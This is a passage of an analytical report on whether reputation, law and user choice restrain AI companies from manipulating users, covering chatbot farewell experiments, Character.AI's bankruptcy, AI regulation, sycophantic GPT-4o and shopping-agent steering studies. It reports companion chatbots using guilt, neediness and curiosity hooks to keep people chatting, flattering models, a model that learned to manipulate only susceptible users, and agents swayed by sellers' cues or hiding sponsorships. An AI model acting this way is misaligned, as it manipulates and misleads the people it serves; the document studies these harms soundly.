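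| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to leave | Bad word of mouth | Perceived liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74* | 67* | 76* |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60* | 52* | 61 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 39 | 66* |
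| Claim to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70* | 62* | 76* |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement refers to messages sent after the hint, and the multiple is large partly because people sent so few after a neutral farewell. The hint kept people in the chat about 80 seconds longer. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked just as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so the tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship.

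Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint. Anger led people to write more after all five replies but not to stay longer, probably because an angry retort is quick to type. The researchers found no sign that guilt played a part, and people did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in over 40 per cent they were polite, sometimes reassuring the chatbot.

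The ratings weaken the argument that concern for reputation will keep companies from manipulating users. Needy and coercive replies raised the intention to leave by 24 to 28 points, and people were about twice as likely to think the company deserved a lawsuit. But the hint, which kept people longest, didn't significantly hurt the company on any measure. The complaint about leaving too soon did little more harm, raising only perceived liability. A company that tested all five would have good reason to keep the hint and drop the rest. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they didn't mind it enough to want to leave. Awareness of manipulation may still help a little. A summary of De Freitas's later work in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

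These ratings measure intentions, and participants in the last experiment were judging an app they had never used. Even the neutral farewell scored 46 out of 100 for intention to leave. Real users may react differently. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that in an earlier study by De Freitas, about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions. Some of them might forgive a possessive reply, or like it. The main experiment did observe behaviour, but it ended within ten minutes of the goodbye. A companion app company could find out whether these farewells drive users away by running a six-month A/B test that counted who still used the app after each kind.

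### Character.AI's lawsuits and its bankruptcy

Character.AI, one of the apps in the audit, has since gone bankrupt after a series of lawsuits, though manipulation may not have been the cause. The app lets people chat with millions of user-made characters, and many of its users were minors. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a breakdown. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the breakdown as closely tied to his romantic relationship with one of the app's characters. His mother sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her case and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

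Character.AI settled that suit and several others in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was responsible. OpenAI has faced similar claims since August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued it over his conversations with ChatGPT. Both companies changed their products before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats that November. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the changes. Still, a credible threat of liability for a child's death seems to change companies' conduct fairly quickly.

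Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

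The accounts support that. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays Koebler's figures from the chief executive's declaration, puts computing costs at $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, a combined average of about $9.5 million a month. Even with peak revenue and no legal bills, it would still have lost over $4 million a month. By August, it was actually losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

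The lawsuits may have done more damage indirectly. Koebler points out that other AI companies also have very high costs, but have been able to raise more money or subsidise their chatbots from other businesses. A company facing claims over the deaths of children would find it harder to attract investors, and shutting teenagers out of the main product probably reduced revenue. So the lawsuits could have determined when the company failed, and perhaps whether it found a rescuer, even if they weren't the main reason it lost money.

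The bankruptcy also weakens the assumption that engagement is profitable, since it shows that a company can hold people's attention very well and still go broke. Computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, according to a court notice described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If that number stayed about the same throughout, the average user cost roughly 50 cents a month in computing in 2025 and never brought in much more than 26 cents a month. Keeping such a user for another 80 seconds loses money unless the extra time leads to a subscription, a purchase or enough ads. The company added ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but neither closed the gap. These losses don't prove that manipulative farewells were unprofitable,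 because the app might have had fewer subscribers without them.

### Laws against manipulative design

Legal liability makes manipulation unprofitable only if the expected penalty exceeds what the manipulation earns. A company that expects a 5 per cent chance of a $100 million penalty faces an expected cost of $5 million, so a practice that earns more than that remains profitable. The effect of liability therefore depends on the chance and size of the penalty, and on what the law prohibits.

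The European Union's AI Act has the most direct ban. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. A system can be covered even if distorting behaviour is its effect and not its aim, which helps to catch products that became manipulative through training or testing.

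De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells match the Act's description of manipulative techniques. They may well be right about the technique, but 80 more seconds of chat is hardly significant harm, and neither is being steered towards a $7 book. The Act's preamble says that harm can accumulate over time, so a case about months of compulsive use by a vulnerable teenager would have a much better chance.

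Since August 2025 the maximum fine has been €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €30 billion, that is €2.1 billion. But small and medium-sized companies face whichever amount is lower, so a start-up with revenue of €40 million could pay at most €2.8 million. This protects young companies from ruinous fines, but it also means that small companion apps risk a smaller fine for manipulation than they would if the fine were the same for every company.

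Federal cases in the United States rest mostly on older laws against deceptive selling. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought cases over what it calls dark patterns, designs that trick people or undermine their choices. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million over confusing buttons that led players to make purchases they didn't want. In September 2025 Amazon agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime membership scheme without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel.

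Whether that sum would deter a company depends on what it is compared with. It was about 0.4 per cent of Amazon's total revenue in 2024, but nearly 6 per cent of its subscription revenue. The FTC estimated that some 35 million customers were affected, so the settlement came to about $71 per customer, or roughly six months of Prime at the annual price of $139. A customer who joined by mistake and took a year to cancel would have paid Amazon nearly twice that. Amazon also spent money serving those members, so the settlement could still have exceeded its profit from them, but it isn't clear that it did.

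Those cases concerned buttons and cancellation pages, which look the same to thousands of people and can be examined in court, whereas conversation is harder to judge. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. This kind of inquiry gathers evidence but imposes no penalty.

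New York and California were among the first states to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, which would be serious for a small app but trivial for a large company. California's law, in effect since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

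Neither law prohibits a chatbot from pleading with someone who wants to leave. An early draft of the California bill would have restricted some techniques that keep people chatting, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this restriction. The remaining provisions deal mainly with suicide, sexual content for minors and disclosure that the chatbot is a machine. A break reminder after three hours comes late, since a chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to share kept people from leaving after only five minutes.

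### Small harms, deniable harms and companies about to close

Reputation and law work best together when harm is severe, visible and traceable to a particular company. A child's death is severe and can usually be traced to a company, and chat logs can help make the harm visible. A court must still decide how much the chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes. The flattering GPT-4o update was less serious, but it was so obvious, and so clearly OpenAI's doing, that complaints were enough to make the company withdraw it.

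Customers have little reason to act on small losses. If slanted recommendations cost ten million people $5 each, the total is $50 million, but no single customer would hire a lawyer or switch assistants over $5. A class action can combine the claims, but many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. Those terms don't bind a regulator, though it has to discover the practice first.

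Deniable steering is harder still to prove. An assistant that adds two caveats to one product and none to another may have said nothing false, and the company can defend each reply as a matter of judgement. An outsider would probably need a court order to run the model with and without the suspected influence, and a court would want some evidence before granting one. Some of the most profitable forms of manipulation may therefore carry the smallest legal and reputational risk, as with the hint in the farewell experiments.

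Both restraints also weaken when a company expects to close. The customer who brings in $1 a year is worth $20 only if the company lasts indefinitely. If the company has a one-in-five chance of closing each year, the same customer is worth $3.20, and a trick that earns $2 is profitable unless the chance of exposure exceeds 62.5 per cent. Fines and damages also deter less, because a company can't pay more than it has. A 10 per cent chance of a $500 million judgment is an expected loss of $50 million for a company that could pay in full, but only $3 million for a company with $30 million in assets.

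Character.AI's sale shows how promises to users can lapse at that stage. In November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million for the app and its users' data. The promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI also tried to keep the buyer's backers secret, which would have kept users from judging the reputation of their conversations' next owner.

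A failing company still has some reason to protect its reputation if it can sell the business, because a buyer will pay for users who are likely to stay. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) put the winning bid, again from Smirks and Pangs, at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of this was cash. The winning bid was a small fraction of the $1 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2023.

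Here the law provided some of the restraint that reputation had not. As Harrison Dupré reports, 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale over children's private data. The judge let the first bid go forward only if Character.AI named its backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Character.AI has since said it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. In early December the sale still needed the court's approval.

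## Whether users can choose their way out

Defenders of the market respond to worries about small, deniable harms by pointing out that users can stop using an assistant without going to court. They argue that people who keep using a flattering or ad-funded assistant evidently want it, so an outsider who calls it manipulative is only criticising their taste. They add that people who don't want it can switch to a rival, pay for a version without ads or change the settings.

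The claim that people want what they use rests on revealed preference, the economists' idea that someone's choices are the best evidence of what they want. This is a sensible starting point, because people know things about their own lives that no company or regulator does. But someone can choose to chat late into the night and regret it every morning. Their behaviour, which is all a company measures when it counts visits, then conflicts with their reflective preference, meaning what they would choose in advance or endorse afterwards.

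### Time that people would rather not spend

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured this difference for social media. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits for each app on their phones. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it immediately.

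Of the participants who could set limits on their use, 78 per cent set ones that restricted it and kept them until the final weeks, though nobody paid them to. On average, those who could set limits used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than those who couldn't, or 16 per cent less. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. People whose use already matched their wishes would have had no reason to pay for limits on it.

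The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut it by 56 minutes a day, and three to six weeks after the payments ended they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the others. Use is therefore partly a habit, which makes a lapse of self-control more harmful because it also raises later use. Allcott and colleagues combined the results in a model and estimated that without self-control problems people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, a reduction of 31 per cent.

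People differ greatly, however. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that 42 per cent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

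People can also use something too much without being worse off for having it. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or 22 cents a day. That comes to about $20 billion a year across all American users, but estimates of a single platform's value to Americans range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

A company that earns money by the minute would lose the income from those 48 minutes if people kept to their plans. But the experiment did not compare different app designs, so it can't show how much of the problem the companies created. The participants, who were volunteers during a pandemic, also reported trouble with exercise, diet and saving for retirement.

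The limits show that users can sometimes protect themselves, but the experiment gave them unusual help because its surveys guided them through setting a limit that matched their own ideal. Most large platforms and devices already offer time limits, but people rarely use them, partly because companies put them deep in the settings menus. Most built-in limits also let users continue as soon as they reach them. The researchers tested versions that made people wait two, five or twenty minutes before extending a limit, on the theory that temptation is weaker when the reward is delayed. A companion app could offer the same delay to users who have trouble leaving, but it would earn less from chats they had wanted to end.

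### Teaching a system by saying no

Users who don't want to leave a product can try to train it instead, by ignoring what they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how hard this is. In the model, a person's deliberate side decides whether to engage with what a system offers, and their impulsive side decides for how long. The system learns from these decisions and offers whatever will hold people's attention longest.

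One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that can keep people talking by validating them, even if this delays their progress. Suppose that a validating session lasts 40 minutes on average and a challenging one lasts 10. Offering validation gets the chatbot more conversation time as long as the user accepts more than a quarter of the validating sessions, since a quarter of 40 minutes is 10. To change that, the user has to turn down more than three out of four, and each refusal leaves them worse off if validation is better than no session at all.

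Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The system steers everyone else towards its own objective. The task becomes much easier if users can send a small signal that takes slight effort, such as pressing an extra button only to show that they don't want this kind of content. The theorem is about idealised users and assumes that the company wants engagement and will respond to it. But it suggests that a company could make its product much easier for users to steer at very little expense.

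Users can also act together. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) show in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* that people can improve recommendations by deliberately clicking on content that the system neglects, so that it reaches others who would like it. This also raises engagement, so a platform that profits from engagement gains from the users' collective action.

### Products that people use but wish did not exist

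Some people stay with a product because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on going without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Their answers could lead to real offers. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give the average answers from current users:

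| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, while the researchers ask others at the university to do the same | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| The student and all other participants at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A student who demands $55 to leave TikTok appears to value it highly, but the same student might pay to be rid of it if others left too. Among students who used a platform but wished it were switched off, 40 per cent of TikTok users and 76 per cent of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. By comparison, only 5 per cent of students would have preferred a maps app not to exist.

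The answers about TikTok are not entirely consistent. Sixty per cent of its users attached a negative value to it when the whole campus would give it up for a month, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. The difference may be because a month's break is a smaller step than abolition.

These findings cast doubt on a standard way to value online services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked users how much money they would accept to leave Facebook while everyone else stayed. That amount can be high even if users would be happier without the service.

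AI assistants probably create less of this pressure than social media, because an assistant's answers don't get worse when a user's friends choose a different one. People may still feel forced to use AI if their classmates or colleagues do, but that pressure doesn't stop them from choosing an honest assistant.

### Readers who expected to forget

The best evidence that people can protect themselves comes from newspaper subscriptions. From May to August 2018, a large European newspaper offered 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall a trial of two or four weeks, either free or for €0.99. For some readers, chosen at random, the trial became a paid subscription unless they cancelled. For the others, it ended automatically. The subscription cost €34.99 a month after a cheaper first two months, and readers had to phone, write or use a contact page to cancel.

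Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, found that automatic renewal made readers 35 per cent less likely to take out any subscription during the trial period. After 20 more months, 23 per cent fewer of them had ever subscribed. Some of those who accepted automatic renewal kept paying for a newspaper they hardly read. The researchers estimate that about half of readers were prone to this, and that these readers had up to an 85 per cent chance each month of failing to cancel an unwanted subscription. At 85 per cent, a reader would pay for nearly six unwanted months on average, or about €200 at the full price.

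But Miller and colleagues estimate that between 83 and 92 per cent of these readers knew about their own inertia, expected to forget, and took the trial only if it was worth the risk. This estimate depends on a model in which people are either fully aware of their inertia or not aware of it at all, though the experiment measured the fall in subscriptions directly.

Automatic renewal brought in more revenue at first. By month 16 the difference in total revenue was no longer statistically significant, although the estimate was still about 2.5 cents higher for each reader who saw the offer. The readers' caution therefore left the practice neither a clear success nor a clear failure. The newspaper could easily have misread the result, because automatic renewal made readers who took the trial 1,200 per cent more likely to become lasting paid subscribers. A manager who looked only at those readers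 would have overlooked everyone who turned the offer down or would have subscribed in some other way.

Other evidence suggests that sellers profit greatly from customers' inertia. When a bank replaces a payment card, the customer has to actively renew each subscription, and many cancel instead. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses data on these replacements to estimate that difficulties with cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue on average. That figure assumes that the same number of people sign up, which was not true at the newspaper. Even so, a company that doubled its revenue per subscriber and lost 35 per cent of its sign-ups would still earn 30 per cent more, so the caution that Miller and colleagues found would not be enough to deter it.

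Newspaper readers were also told in the offer that the subscription would renew, and most adults have dealt with such offers before. But no assistant's terms include a warning that it will agree with users too readily or describe unsponsored products less warmly, so users often don't expect this and can't refuse it in advance.

### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

In August 2025 many users publicly defended a flattering assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts without notice (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, by someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that some people had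 stopped paying. Within days Sam Altman promised to bring the model back, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again.

This is a serious problem for the view that users simply fail to notice flattery. These users had compared the two models, could explain what they valued in the older one, and were willing to pay for it, so their preference was a considered one. Some of what they valued was also real, since a friendly conversation can help a lonely person.

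But their endorsement is weaker evidence that the advice is good. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate replies more highly when the replies take their side, and someone who has been told for months that they are right may struggle to judge whether they were. A fairer test would copy the book-shopping experiment by showing users where the model had agreed with something false, then asking whether they still wanted to use that model. No such test appears to have been published.

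OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date in its *Model release notes*. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

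The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how many people like a flattering assistant, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and OpenAI had meanwhile made its newer models warmer in response to the complaints. The episode also shows the limits of choice, since OpenAI brought the model back after users protested, but only for six months and only for people who paid. Users who still wanted it after that had to try to rebuild it through OpenAI's service for software developers.

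### Personality settings and ad-free plans

ChatGPT users can now pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant is. Like a time limit, these settings let people decide while calm what will apply when they are upset. But an assistant's warmth doesn't determine whether it will endorse a bad plan or explain why the plan will fail. A user who turns the warmth down may therefore believe they have dealt with flattery when they have only changed its tone.

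An instruction aimed at accuracy might work better. In Naveed and Fain's tests, one made a model much more accurate under pressure. Any user can type one for free, but they have to know they need it and accept a less pleasant assistant.

There appear to be no published figures on how many people choose less agreeable settings, or on how many pay for a ChatGPT plan mainly to avoid ads. In Pandora's experiment, the great majority of listeners put up with extra ads, and more of the rest left than paid to avoid them. Paying also removes only the ads that a company discloses.

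### Shopping agents in a marketplace that steers them

Perhaps users could have a machine watch for manipulation for them. A shopping agent doesn't get tired or hungry, and it can read the small print on a thousand products. If every buyer had one, sellers' tricks might stop working, and sellers would have to compete on price and quality.

In September 2026, Li, Epperson and colleagues tested this in *CAVEAT*. They built nine imitation marketplaces, including a general shop, a grocery service and a site for holiday lodgings, and gave AI agents 52 shopping tasks. Each request had exactly one best answer, such as the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. The agents shopped in two versions of each marketplace. The products, prices and facts were the same in both, but one version used eight common ways of steering customers, including sponsored placement, slanted rankings, costs that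 appear late, and claims of scarcity. The steering version contained no false information. It promoted randomly chosen products, but never the best one.

Without steering, the agents bought the best product 78.6 per cent of the time. With steering, they did so 17.3 per cent of the time. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0 to 53.8 per cent. The researchers also tested some of the methods separately on this model, using the 20 tasks in the general shop:

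| Steering in the general shop | Share of purchases that were the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Costs that appear late | 83.3% |
| Slanted ranking | 75.0% |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
| All eight methods | 51.7% |
| All eight methods, with the model on a high reasoning setting | 90.0% |

Agents often stopped looking too early. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, the number of agents that looked at it rose from 45 of 60 to all 60, but the number that bought it rose from 0 to 48. Agents also assumed priorities that the user hadn't stated. If a request mentioned low weight before battery life, they tended to treat weight as more important. Some chose a product before finding out the full price, as many StubHub visitors did.

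A real shop may not use all eight methods at once. The headline score counts choosing the second-best laptop as a failure, so it doesn't show how much money a user would lose. Li and colleagues also didn't test people, who might have done worse than the agents in the same shops. The experiment therefore shows that agents don't eliminate steering, but not whether they reduce it.

### One sentence can be worth a fifth of the price

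Sellers, like marketplaces, can influence agents. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, asked AI models to choose between two closely matched products, one of which had an extra sentence in its description. They then raised the price of that product until the model chose it only half the time. This price increase measures what the sentence is worth to the seller. The table gives the results for headphones.

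| Sentence in the product description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| A claim to be the best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", when the rival's says 1 in 10 returns it | 22.3% | 7.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | None, as it put the model off |

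The best-seller claim would let a seller charge GPT-4o's user about $17 more for a $130 pair of headphones. Not all of this is manipulation, because popularity and expert approval can be real evidence of quality. But the sentence about buyers who keep the product gives the same fact as the rival's description in more flattering words.

At equal prices, every model that did the task properly chose the expert-recommended product at least three quarters of the time, so a low figure doesn't mean that a model ignores a claim. Claude Sonnet just responded more strongly when the price rose. The tests covered two kinds of product and used some older models, so the exact percentages matter less than the differences between models.

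Those differences create a new opportunity for sellers. A shop can't test thousands of sentences on one human customer, but it can test them on the model that millions of customers use. If many people rely on the same agent, a seller has to find its weakness only once. When Buecheler and colleagues retested the most effective of nine sentences, its effect was 13 percentage points larger than the average of the nine.

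### Better models, and who pays for the agent

More capable models resist steering better. On the low reasoning setting, with all eight methods in use in the general shop, GPT-5 never bought the best product, GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 51.7 per cent. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's rate to 90 per cent, as the table shows. If this trend continues, agents could soon handle an ordinary shop well.

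A larger shop was much harder. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol, on its high reasoning setting, five tasks with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. Without steering, it found the best product 90 per cent of the time. With steering, it failed in all 50 attempts, stopping on the first page each time. The unsteered result shows that the model could do the task, so it failed because of how it searched.

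The researchers largely fixed this by changing the software around the model. The agent had to write down the user's requirements before it started, and before buying it could use a tool that checked whether it had searched enough. In the large shop, its success rate rose from 0 to 80 per cent. Putting similar advice in the model's instructions instead raised it to only 13 per cent. In the general shop, where the researchers tested a smaller model, the new software took 2.6 times as long to run.

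Careful shopping therefore costs money, and an agent's maker has to decide whether to spend it. A company that charges a flat monthly fee saves on computing if its agent stops at page one, and the user will probably never learn what was on page 40. A company that earns commission has another reason to stop there if the products on page one carry high commissions.

Advertisers have also begun to pay for the information that agents receive. Agents often look things up through outside tools, many of which use a standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible tool servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57 per cent. This is a minimum, because the researchers could not examine servers that require a login. Only 9.3 per cent of the ads they found were explicitly marked as sponsored,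 and 65 per cent of the links hid where they led.

Even a clear label may not reach the user, because the user sees only what the agent passes on. The models that Wu and colleagues tested often failed to mention a sponsorship. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard label that the user's software would display whatever the model writes.

A buyer's agent helps most when the buyer can say exactly what they want, as in CAVEAT. It helps much less when the buyer is unsure what they want or needs protection from the assistant itself. The agent is usually an assistant made by one of the same companies, so relying on it to resist sellers means trusting its maker.

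### When choice restrains a company

Users can restrain a company by leaving, but only if they know what it is doing, have a better product to go to, can switch easily, and still want to leave when it is time to switch. Each condition reduces the number who leave. Suppose half of all users notice a manipulative feature, 60 per cent of those know of a better assistant, 60 per cent of those think switching is worth the trouble, and two thirds of those switch. Then 12 per cent of all users leave.

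That can be enough to make the feature lose the company money. If the feature raises income per remaining user by 10 per cent, losing 12 per cent of users leaves the company about 3 per cent worse off. But if only a fifth of users notice it, as in the book-shopping experiment, fewer than 5 per cent leave and the company ends up almost 5 per cent better off. Choice is therefore a much better defence against ads and renewal terms, which people can see, than against slanted advice.

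A watchful minority can protect everyone else only if the company has to treat all its users alike. Miller and colleagues tried to predict from readers' browsing which of them were unaware of their inertia, so that the newspaper could offer those readers automatic renewal, but the predictions were of little use. An assistant's maker has far more information about its users, because people tell the assistant about their worries, their habits and how readily they take advice. A company whose product manipulated only the most susceptible users, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do, would give its most watchful users no reason to leave.
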